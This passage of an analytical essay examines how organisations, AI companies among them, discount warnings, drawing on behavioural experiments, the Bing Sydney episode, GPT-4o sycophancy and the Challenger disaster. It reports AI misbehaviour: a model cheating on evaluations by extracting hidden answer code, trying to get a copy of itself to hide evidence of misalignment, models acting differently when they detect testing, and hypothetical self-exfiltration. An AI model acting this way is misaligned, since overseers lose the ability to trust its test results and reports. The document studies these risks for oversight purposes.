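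Many of the dictators seem to have taken more than half and then come to believe that people with higher credits deserve more. Greed alone would have given them no reason to favour a stranger. Spiekermann notes that they may instead have identified with the stranger who was in the same position as they had been. But if Konow is right, they made the choice first and adopted the principle afterwards. An executive who has already continued past one warning might likewise adopt a standard of proof that makes her decision look right, and then sincerely apply it to the next warning.

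People can also misjudge what others would accept. In an experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez (2013), which Spiekermann also describes, a proposer could split $10 equally with a receiver, keep $8, or toss a coin to decide between the two. Proposers gained from the coin toss on average, and 81% of them called it fair, compared with 51% of receivers. Proposers guessed that 76% of receivers would call it fair. A company that thinks the public would accept the risk it is taking could be making the same mistake, and could check by asking the public.

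Testing for concealment requires a different kind of experiment, in which people know the truth and can hide it. Ockenfels and Werner (2012) had 701 members of the public play a game through the website of a German newspaper. One player, called the dictator, had either €1,000 or €3,000 to share with another. Spiekermann explains that a dictator with €3,000 could give €500 and let the other person assume it was half of the smaller sum. Among dictators with €3,000, 7.6% gave exactly €500 when the other person wouldn't learn the true amount, compared with 2.6% when the other person would.

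About one dictator in twenty seems to have used the secrecy to look fairer than they were, far fewer than the 40% who avoided information in the other experiments. The games are too different for a close comparison, but the numbers fit the common-sense view that more people will avoid an awkward fact than knowingly hide one.

### How denial spreads through a group

Spiekermann notes that a biased belief is much easier to keep when everyone around you has it too. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) built an economic model of how such a belief can persist this way in a company or market, even if each member behaves rationally.

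The model assumes that people's expectations affect how they feel now, so someone who expects a disaster feels dread before it happens. When bad news reaches the whole group, each member can take it seriously or explain it away. Those who explain it away avoid the dread but make worse decisions.

Her colleagues' decisions affect how bad things will get for her. In a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that dread makes her worse off by a fifth of the loss she expects, and that denial makes her worse off by 4 because it leads to bad decisions.

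- If her colleagues are realistic and act on the warning, she expects a loss of 10. Dread costs her 2, which is less than 4, so she faces the facts.
- If her colleagues are in denial and carry on with a dangerous project, she expects a loss of 30. Dread now costs her 6, so denial is the cheaper choice.

In the second case, her denial makes things worse for everyone else, which gives them more reason to deny the danger too. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". The same group with the same evidence could end up entirely realistic or entirely deluded, depending on how people expect each other to react.

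Denial doesn't spread if it helps other people. Suppose her colleagues are too optimistic about a harmless project, work hard on it and share the proceeds with her. Her expected loss might drop to 5 and the dread it causes her to 1, so she has even less reason to fool herself. If her colleagues' denial doesn't affect her, it makes her no more or less likely to fool herself.

Bénabou also shows that in a hierarchy, denial or realism passes down from leaders to subordinates. This makes sense in the example, because a chief executive's mistake can do a junior researcher great harm, while the junior researcher's mistake rarely harms the chief executive much. In a version of the model where people choose whether to learn the news, Bénabou finds that avoiding it also spreads when one person's ignorance increases the risks that others bear.

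Companies building potentially catastrophic AI fit the conditions for contagious denial quite well. If a colleague ignores a real danger, everyone at the company is more likely to die, and a researcher can't escape that risk by resigning. The model gives less reason to expect shared denial about harm that falls only on outsiders, such as a break-in at another company.

Public statements by AI company staff don't fit this prediction very well. Many of them signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, and several chief executives talk openly about catastrophe, which people in denial about the general danger don't usually do. They could still be in denial about the model they are working on, where the news is more immediate and accepting it would require them to act. Bénabou's theory also covers groups that talk themselves into fatalism. "Someone else will build it anyway" could be an example,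 if people believe it because it excuses them from a difficult choice.

The model shows that rational people could delude each other in this way, but it doesn't measure how often they do. It also helps explain why companies are ambivalent about internal critics. Some shared optimism is useful because it keeps people working through setbacks, and a critic can damage that optimism even when she is right.

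### An AI race between volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired online volunteers, who each played a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe step, which moved them forward by 1, and an unsafe step, which moved them forward by 1.5.

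The unsafe step also earned more points immediately. If both players chose the safe step, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose the unsafe step, they earned 2 each. If only one chose the unsafe step, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew how long the race would last. Whoever had gone further at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

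Only the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's steps that were unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For instance, a winner in the 60% group who had taken unsafe steps half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people from the second round onward.

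The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected people to take the unsafe step less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but people took it about 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected people's general appetite for risk to affect how they behaved in the race. They measured this appetite by having people choose among six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70, but the choice didn't predict behavior in the race.

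In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, people took the unsafe step 64% of the time. This is at most weak evidence that people respond to risk when the difference in risk is large enough. 69% of this group were South African, compared with 23% and 43% of the other groups, and the difference in how often people took the unsafe step was not statistically significant in regressions that accounted for background and for partners influencing each other.

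The 60% and 90% groups may have behaved the same way because the rules of the game made getting slightly ahead very profitable in both. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe, a player who also stays safe ties and earns 59 points. A player who takes one unsafe step wins outright and, allowing for a possible setback, can expect to earn about 103 points in the 60% group and 99 in the 90% group.

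The finding in the paper's title came from unplanned analyses. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player was behind raised her odds of taking an unsafe step by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant (*p* = 0.113) when the same model left out her first-round choice. Among players who had just taken an unsafe step, the pattern disappeared or slightly reversed. This is weak evidence that falling behind makes people reckless, and the title overstates the finding.

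The rival's behaviour was a better predictor of unsafe steps. In the same models, a player's odds of taking one were nearly twice as high if her rival had just done so. But the odds were only about 1.3 times as high in the type of regression the researchers had planned in advance, and that result narrowly missed significance. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these are associations, since each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race. Every pair was competing, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would have played without a rival.

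Even if the effect of falling behind is real, it doesn't show that competition distorts how people judge risk. The participants didn't have to judge the risk, because the screen displayed it in every round. Their unsafe steps were also often sensible. In the 60% group, a player facing a rival who always played unsafe would earn 5.4 points by staying safe for nine rounds, but about 27 on average by matching the rival, after allowing for setbacks. A player who was behind also risked little, since only winners could suffer a setback. The experiment is better evidence for the rational case for continuing than for motivated reasoning.

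The researchers' model of the game supports this reading, because none of the strategies that did best in it requires anyone to misunderstand the danger. They compared a few simple strategies to see which would spread if people copied whatever earned more. Always being unsafe did best when the maximum risk was 10%. At 60%, the best strategy was to start unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it was to start safe and then copy the rival.

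If the same is true of AI companies, replacing a bold chief executive with a cautious one might help less than people hope, because the cautious one would face the same rivals. But one choice between small gambles is weak evidence for that. The game also left out the risk to others, because a winner's setback hurt only the winner.

### From volunteers to executives

Participants in these experiments avoided facts, adjusted their idea of fairness or took gambles with known odds, but none had to estimate how dangerous something was. Someone who does these things might plausibly also judge a 10% risk to be 1% when the lower number suits her, but the experiments don't show this. Researchers could test it by adapting Konow's second task. They could remove the names from a set of safety results, then ask for a probability of disaster from executives who had built a similar model and from experts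 with no stake in it. Lower numbers from the executives would suggest bias, though the executives might also know more about the technology.

Grossman and Hua report that people avoid information more when fairness costs them more, which supports the idea that billions of dollars would bias an executive far more than a dollar biases a student. But the harm from a wrong decision about AI is also much greater, and it could include the executive's own death. No dictator in these games risked anything like that, so the experiments don't show whether the money or the danger would influence an executive more.

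The setting also differs, because a player in a dictator game chooses anonymously, usually alone and only once, while executives have advisers, lawyers and colleagues who may later testify about what they knew. Grossman and Hua find that the possibility of being exposed or punished by others can change how often people stay ignorant, though it doesn't always deter them. Ignorance can also protect people from blame, so an executive who expects an investigation might have more reason not to ask. Field trials with professionals, such as one that changed how auditors were paid, come closer to these conditions.

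These experiments are more informative about money than about the fear of losing power, because the participants had little power to lose. A dictator controlled a stranger's payment for a few minutes, and a volunteer in the race could lose a lead worth £2. No participant had to judge evidence that might make them lose control of a company or career they had spent years building.

The experiments also measure averages. If 40% of people avoid an unwelcome fact, an outsider can't tell from that figure whether a particular chief executive would. But the experiments do undermine one common defence. Leaders often say with apparent sincerity that money has no influence on their judgement, and they may well believe it. Many of Konow's participants seem to have been sincere in their biased judgements too, and they had only a few dollars to gain.

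Accusing leaders of bad faith may make the problem worse. Vu suggests that heavy moral pressure threatens people's self-image, giving them a reason to avoid information, though she says this needs more testing. She recommends making the ethical option the default instead. For an AI company, that could mean running safety tests automatically and sending the results to every decision-maker, so nobody has to choose to see them.

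## How does a warning become ambiguous or get discounted inside an organisation?

A company can overlook a danger without anyone deciding to ignore it. A warning usually passes through several people before it reaches someone who can order a halt, and each may have a fair reason to take it a little less seriously.

### A harmless explanation and a quick fix

In February 2023 Microsoft released a preview of a chatbot built into its search engine, Bing. Within days the chatbot told a *New York Times* columnist, Kevin Roose, that its name was Sydney, it wanted to escape the search engine and it was in love with him (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*).

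Microsoft explained replies of this kind in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of testing. It said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the model could lose track of which question it was answering, and that it sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft added that most users wouldn't see this because it took a lot of prompting.

This explanation was plausible, because a language model continues the text it is given, so a long, hostile conversation can make its replies more hostile. Sydney also had no means of carrying out its threats. But Microsoft mostly explained when the chatbot misbehaved, and said much less about why its training had left it prone to that behaviour.

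Microsoft's fix followed from this explanation. The company capped conversations at five turns each, with a limit of fifty turns a day, according to Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft*. It soon allowed six turns per conversation and said it intended to go higher. Bing also began ending the conversation when users asked about Sydney or its feelings. A cap like this keeps users away from the conditions in which a model misbehaves without changing the model. Once the bad replies stop, people also have less reason to look for the cause, and fewer examples to study if they do.

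The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, argues that the patches fixed nothing fundamental, and points to Sydney-like characters that users later elicited from other companies' models. This is weak evidence about the original fault because, by Gwern's own account, those models had probably been trained on a lot of text about Sydney, so they may have been imitating it.

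### Who has to prove what

The fictional committee in *AI 2027* asked for proof of danger when it could have asked for proof of safety. A company that first asks for proof of safety can also end up asking for proof of danger if its test results are ambiguous.

In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, got an ambiguous result from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

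When METR counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, it estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Excluding attempts that involved cheating raised the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out that the lowest figure would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

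METR said that none of these numbers was a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It based this on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR was open about this and may well be right. But GPT-5.6 Sol would not have passed a rule that required a working measurement to show it was below the threshold.

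Under the standard scoring, a model that cheats on tasks it could have done honestly also gets a lower time horizon, so cheating makes it look less capable and therefore safer. Anyone who saw only the 11.3-hour figure would miss both the uncertainty and the cheating, which is itself a warning sign.

### When the metrics look good

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A few days later the company published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a frank account of its decision to release the update.

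Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of flattery for some time, but the company had no pre-release test for it. OpenAI released the update on the basis of its good results, despite a concern that nobody could quite define.

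Those numbers were poor evidence on this point. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and then checked the result partly by whether users liked it. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well on that check because it flattered them. The testers used a different standard, so they could notice something that the ratings could not show.

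Averages can also hide rare failures. Microsoft reported in its post about Bing's first week that 71% of users' ratings of Bing's answers were positive, which could be true even if a small number of conversations were very disturbing.

OpenAI had also judged the parts of the update separately. Several changes had each looked beneficial, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main training signal that had been keeping flattery in check.

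OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, realised by Sunday that something was wrong, and began a full reversal on Monday. It promised that testers' judgement could block future launches even when the metrics looked good. The quick reversal and frank account suggest an honest mistake. However, OpenAI wrote the account itself and didn't say whether anyone had considered what the company would lose from a delay.

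### Reports that don't reach the top

Sydney had apparently misbehaved months before Roose talked to it. In November 2022 a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had called her "irrelevant and doomed" and told her that nobody would listen if she reported it. Mollman could not confirm that the exchange was genuine, but it resembles later exchanges, and Microsoft confirmed that it had been testing a chat feature called Sydney in India since late 2020. The thread is no longer on Microsoft's forum, but Willison (2023) notes that an archived copy survives.

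The prediction about reporting it was nearly right. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023) describes a support agent who didn't seem to know what the complaint was about and asked whether it concerned Bing. After the release, Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Microsoft's web services, said that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type", but he later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. Users in India seem to have discovered the behaviour easily, although Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such behaviour would be impossible to discover in the lab.

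Parakhin's mistake looks innocent, since few executives read support forums. The complaint never got past the lowest level of the company, so managers had no chance to soften it.

Toning down a warning is harder to document because each change can be small. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 30% chance of a serious problem, and each of four managers cuts the figure by a third before passing it on, on the assumption that the person below worries too much. The chief executive hears about 6%. Each manager may have made a sensible correction without knowing that the others were making the same one.

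Outside evaluators may also need a company's approval to publish their findings. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.

Sometimes a company skips the review that would have produced a warning. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing*, relaying a *New Yorker* investigation, reports that Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on Bing users in India without clearance from the two companies' joint safety board. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and one of its directors heard about it only informally, after a board meeting. Microsoft first denied using GPT-4 there, then confirmed it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s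 safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in the lawsuit that the model itself was not a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents for more powerful ones.

### Responsible people in an irresponsible company

A company could behave irresponsibly even if everyone who works there is responsible. For example, a company facing bankruptcy may be able to survive only by taking a risk that could end the world. As in Gan's model, it can lose only its business, so bankruptcy and the end of the world are equally bad for it financially. Its employees would think the end of the world is worse, but the company may still take the risk.

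A researcher who refuses to work on a dangerous project may lose her job, while the company loses only the time it takes to replace her. Her refusal might stop the project if her colleagues refused too, but she usually can't be sure that they would. The people most afraid of a catastrophe may never apply, or may leave because they feel sidelined, so the remaining staff are calmer on average. If teams don't see each other's results, each may know about one weak warning sign without anyone knowing about all of them. Many employees also believe, perhaps correctly, that a worse company would take their company's place if it failed.

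None of this requires a plan, which makes the argument plausible but also hard to test. If an investigator finds no evidence that a company screens out worried applicants, a critic can reply that the screening is more subtle. Employees may also be calm because most people in any industry don't have strong beliefs about where their employer's technology is heading. The argument would be stronger with evidence about particular decisions, such as who objected, what they knew and whether they had a way to find others who agreed.

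### When the test itself is in doubt

Some evidence is ambiguous before anyone at the company interprets it. Frontier models often show evaluation awareness, meaning they recognise that they are being tested, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). The paper provides a way to measure both how well models recognise tests and how recognisable each test is. But recognising a test is not the same as behaving differently because of it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 openly available models, warns that safety claims based on test scores can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

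Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, makes both bad and good results weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A flag raises the chance of danger to 47%, and a pass lowers it to about 2%. Now suppose half of the dangerous models that the test would have caught detect the test and behave well. Some safe models also detect it and misbehave because nobody will get hurt, so the test now flags 20% of safe models. A flag then raises the chance of danger to only 18%, and a pass lowers it to about 8%. A company that wants to continue can dismiss a flag by saying that the model detected that the situation wasn't real, but then it should also trust a pass less.

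A warning can also become ambiguous when a model doesn't write out its reasoning. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, though OpenAI says it didn't intend this. Written reasoning can reveal bad intent or clear a model of suspicion. If a model deletes an important file, for example, its reasoning may show that it misread an instruction. Without that reasoning, its developers may be unable to tell an accident from sabotage.

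METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour partly reassuring. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI noticed and reported it, which suggests the company would also notice something worse. The incidents OpenAI had reported included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

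METR's position is consistent, though it may sound contradictory. If catching minor misbehaviour makes hidden misalignment less likely, then finding none must make it more likely. A company that feels reassured both when it catches its model cheating and when the cheating stops can't be learning much about hidden misalignment from either result.

### Five weak signs

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is seriously misaligned. It then finds five warning signs, each three times as likely to appear if the model is seriously misaligned as if it isn't.

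Suppose the probability of danger is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and one warning sign triples those odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. A team that looks at this sign alone can fairly say that a harmless explanation is more likely, and close the case. If the next team sees another such sign but starts again from 10%, it also reaches 25% and closes its case. This can happen five times without any team misjudging the sign in front of it.

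The mistake is to start again from 10% each time. If each team started from where the last one finished, the estimate would rise to 25% after the first sign, then to 50%, 75%, 90% and 96%. Each sign triples the odds, so five signs raise them from 1:9 to 243:9.

This calculation assumes that the signs are independent, meaning that if you already knew whether the danger was real, seeing one sign wouldn't help you predict the next. In practice, warning signs often overlap. If each sign after the first multiplies the odds by only 1.5, because it partly repeats what the company already knew, the probability that the danger is real rises to about 63%. If all five signs are reports of the same event, the probability stays at 25%.

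A shared harmless cause can reduce the probability of danger even when that cause is unlikely. Suppose each sign appears 60% of the time if the danger is real and 20% of the time if it isn't. If there is also a 1% chance of a software fault that would produce all five signs in any model, safe or dangerous, the probability of danger after five signs falls from 96% to about 48%. Five signs would very rarely appear together in a safe model by chance, so even a rare fault becomes a serious rival explanation.

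Clean results count too. With the same numbers, each test that could have produced a warning sign but didn't halves the odds of danger. Five signs and five clean results, all independent and with no software fault, give a probability of about 46%. People will therefore overestimate the danger if they collect only the alarming results, and underestimate it if they dismiss those results one at a time.

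### Would a bigger warning settle the matter?

Some people who doubt that AI is catastrophically dangerous say they will take the risk seriously after a "warning shot", an event that reveals the danger but does limited harm. Gwern objects that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because when no disaster follows, one person sees a narrow escape and another sees proof that the fears were overblown. Early attempts by AI systems to manipulate people are also likely to be clumsy and even funny, as Sydney's were, and people get used to them. Sociologists call this the normalisation of deviance, and its best-known examples are NASA's space shuttle disasters.

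The arithmetic partly supports Gwern. Suppose a sign is three times as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it isn't. Someone who thought the danger 10% likely should now think it 25% likely, but someone who started at 0.1% should rise only to 0.3%. Both are reasoning correctly, but only the first has much reason to feel warned. If the sign were 1,000 times as likely to appear when the danger is real, the first person would rise to 99% and the second to 50%. People who start with very different estimates can therefore agree that a sign is alarming if it is hard enough to explain innocently.

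Some people expect a flagrant case to change minds, such as a company catching a model defeating its security and copying itself to outside computers. That model would have shown both impressive ability and an apparent intention to escape. A model that sometimes writes insecure code, or talks about escaping when a user pushes it to, leaves much more room for doubt. But the clear evidence might come too late, because a model able to escape might already be too dangerous to contain.

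People can also accept a warning and fail to act on it. Soares (2022), who works on AI risk, draws this lesson from COVID-19 in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*. He had hoped that the pandemic would lead governments to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. That research has few defenders and little money behind it compared with AI, yet governments kept funding it. He concluded that governments would be even less likely to restrain AI after a warning. But nobody has established whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, so it was an ambiguous warning about this research.

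Commenters replied to Soares that governments had acted strongly on other threats, including terrorism after the September 11 attacks, the Y2K computer bug and asteroids. One suggested that governments respond better when a threat affects decision-makers personally, its harm comes at a definite time and a response is already available. A defender of Soares answered that AI is a harder problem than any of these.

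A shock can also lead to the wrong response. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, the US tripled the budget of its National Science Foundation by 1959, according to the essay *Warning shots*. The US took the warning seriously but responded by racing. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post that favours an immediate halt to frontier development, suggests that a cyberattack by AI might likewise lead people to demand more AI for defence. A pandemic that someone created with AI's help might never be traced to AI. The post argues that a warning will produce restraint only if it is sudden and surprising, people blame AI for it, and they turn against further development while there is still time.

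A warning can build up over several events. Five independent signs of the ordinary kind would raise even the estimate of the person who started at 0.1% to about 20%. The break-ins of 2026 may have worked this way, since several companies disclosed similar incidents within a few months and calls to slow down grew over the same period.

### When the harmless explanation is right

In the example of the five signs, a manager who sees only one sign and picks the harmless explanation will be right three times out of four, so she will come to expect false alarms. If a company halted for every sign of this strength, most of the halts would be unnecessary, and its staff might reasonably stop reporting such signs.

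So the company has to find out which explanations are right, and it can often do this by testing what they predict. If long, provoking conversations caused Sydney's behaviour, short, friendly ones should never produce it, and Microsoft could have checked by running thousands of them. If a software fault caused five warning signs, they should disappear when somebody reruns the tests on different software. An explanation that fits any result, such as "the model was only playing a role", deserves less weight until somebody can say what result would count against it.

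Engineers can test a patch in a similar way, by looking for related faults that it doesn't cover. If a model no longer tampers with one set of checks but now tampers with another, the patch removed only a symptom.

Somebody also has to record how likely the harmless explanation seemed when the company accepted it, and review all the cases together, including the closed ones. If a company closes 100 cases at 75% confidence, about 25 of the explanations should be wrong. If it has never reopened any, probably nobody rechecked them.

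## What did other industries and governments do with their own warnings?

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. On many earlier flights, NASA had seen the fault that destroyed it, and each time judged the shuttle safe to fly again. A public inquiry later questioned the people involved, so historians can follow the last warning almost hour by hour.

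### The night before Challenger's launch

The shuttle's two solid-fuel booster rockets were built in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. On January 27 engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). They feared that cold, stiff rubber would seal too slowly to hold back the hot gas. On the coldest earlier launch, a year before, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and gas had blown past some of them, leaving black soot.

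Thiokol raised this with NASA managers that evening in a teleconference, which the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed from testimony. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. The evidence was ambiguous, because gas had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F. When somebody asked Roger Boisjoly, one of the most worried engineers, to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. George Hardy of NASA said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran NASA's booster project, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and that it might ground the shuttle until April.

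Mulloy's objection shows how a short delay can become a long one. Earlier that day, Thiokol had suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon, which would have disrupted NASA very little, but a rule against launching below 53°F could have grounded the shuttle for months. People deciding whether to heed one warning are often also deciding how to treat similar warnings later.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk off the line and took about thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior of them, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without the engineers, and Thiokol recommended launching. Lund testified that his company had always had to prove that a flight was ready, but that night it had tried to prove that the booster would fail and couldn't. Probably nobody could have proved that. Richard Feynman, a physicist on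 the Commission, pointed out that five of the joints held the next morning, so an engineer who claimed to have proved that they would all fail would have been wrong.

At about 11:30 that night Mulloy spoke by phone to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme. Mulloy told him that rough seas might stop ships from recovering the boosters, but didn't mention the argument about the O-rings. He later testified that his own level had resolved the issue and that no rule required him to pass it up. William Lucas, the head of Mulloy's NASA centre, heard about the engineers' concern but didn't pass it on either, saying the "reporting chain" didn't require it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* (1986). Aldrich, two other senior officials and the launch director testified that they hadn't known of Thiokol's objections, and the launch director said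 he would have stopped the launch.

The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their minds "to accommodate a major customer". Mason said that NASA's remarks hadn't made much difference to him. But a manager who had been rationalising would probably say the same and believe it, so his testimony doesn't settle whether NASA's remarks influenced him.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

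Feynman asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle flight was to end in disaster. Their answers ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers, according to *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the Commission's report. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

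Engineers also disagreed with each other about the chance that the shuttle's main engines would fail. Those at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, put it at 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers put it at 1 in 300, and an independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Rocketdyne's engineers had a product to defend, and their estimate was closer to management's than to the one from NASA's engineers. Four opinions are too few to prove a pattern, but these are consistent with the idea that having a stake in the answer lowers a person's estimate of the risk.

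The shuttle's record before Challenger was weak evidence for which camp was right. The first 24 flights had a 79% chance of all succeeding if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, and an almost 100% chance if it was the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. That record was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely if the managers were right. Officials still treated each success as evidence that flying with damaged seals was safe. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

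Feynman also described how the standards slipped. Hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of a third of its radius, and tests showed that the ring would fail only if the cut was a full radius deep. Officials called this a safety factor of three, but the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all. Feynman argued that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed. NASA also loosened its standard for cracked turbine blades in the main engines. It stopped counting a crack as a failure and counted only a complete break, so by the new definition no engine had ever failed.

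Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure and didn't choose between them. The managers might have wanted to assure the government of NASA's perfection to keep the money coming, or they might have believed the figure because they weren't talking to their own engineers. He found that standards had held in one part of the shuttle, the flight software. A separate group tested it as a hostile customer would and treated any error as very serious. The software work faced the same budget and schedule pressures, so those pressures didn't have to lower standards everywhere. Even so, managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests.

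### A gamble or a habit?

The Commission's report led many readers to think that NASA's managers had knowingly gambled to keep to their schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first shared this view, but changed her mind over most of a decade. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she recalls that she chose the case as an example of misconduct and began with three apparent rule violations. She then found that the managers had followed NASA's rules. For instance, the Commission was angry that Mulloy had "waived" a launch constraint on the boosters before six consecutive flights. Vaughan learned that a constraint required an extra review before launch, and that a waiver was the signed record of an exception granted after that review.

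She calls this the "normalization of deviance". When O-rings first came back damaged, engineers took it as a sign of danger. They analysed the damage, concluded that the joint could tolerate it and classed it as an acceptable risk. Then the shuttle flew safely, and the damage they had accepted became the standard for judging the next case. For example, if engineers each time accept damage up to 20% worse than the worst they have accepted before, after eight such increases they could be accepting more than four times the original damage.

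Vaughan found that managers and engineers had taken these steps together. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves concluded in earlier analyses that the risk was acceptable. Outsiders couldn't easily correct that judgment, because a day of argument at the lowest level of review had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes by the time it reached the top. She also doubts that schedule pressure overrode everything else. NASA had already delayed Challenger three times, and the same booster engineers had once obtained a two-month delay.

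The dispute affects which remedies would work. Vaughan, in *Rational choice situated action and the social control of organizations*, describes the rival view as the "amoral calculator" model, in which individuals break rules when they stand to gain more than they lose. Heavier penalties could deter such people, but would do little to change the behavior of people who think they are following the rules.

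In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, Allinson (1998) replies to Vaughan that calling the Challenger launch a mistake excuses people who made choices. Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, complained to Vaughan, "You make us sound like puppets." Allinson says that NASA picked Thiokol's joint although its design ranked last of four for engineering, and that Vaughan's own book says top officials purposely weakened the internal safety system. Nobody told the astronauts about the engineers' warning. He argues that even if the managers broke no rule by keeping quiet, some emergencies call for breaking rules.

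Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, finds most of Vaughan's case persuasive but thinks she relies too heavily on the fact that people followed procedure, since people can also use procedure as cover. She also had limited access to events inside Thiokol. Its engineers had no hard data to support their very unusual recommendation against launching, so they may have been more worried beforehand than the documents show.

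Vaughan's account works better for the years before the launch than for the final night. By then the cold was outside all previous experience, the contractor had advised against launching, and managers had shut the engineers out of the decision. Her account also leaves room for self-interest. NASA's budget depended on frequent launches, and nearly every revision of the standard helped keep the shuttle flying. If the engineers had only been making errors, some should have grounded it. The pattern looks like rationalising by a whole organisation. The silence towards Aldrich is harder to classify. The Presidential Commission found that NASA had also played down the joint problems in management briefings as they grew worse.

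NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 after foam broke off the fuel tank and hit its wing. Foam had been hitting shuttles for years, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance issue. People at NASA already knew from Challenger that ignoring a warning like this could destroy a shuttle. The second loss suggests that knowing the danger of ignoring warnings, and replacing the people who ignored them, isn't enough to stop it from happening again.

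### Exxon and the tobacco companies

NASA's documents mostly show people who believed the shuttle was safe, whereas Exxon's and the cigarette makers' documents contradict what the companies told the public.

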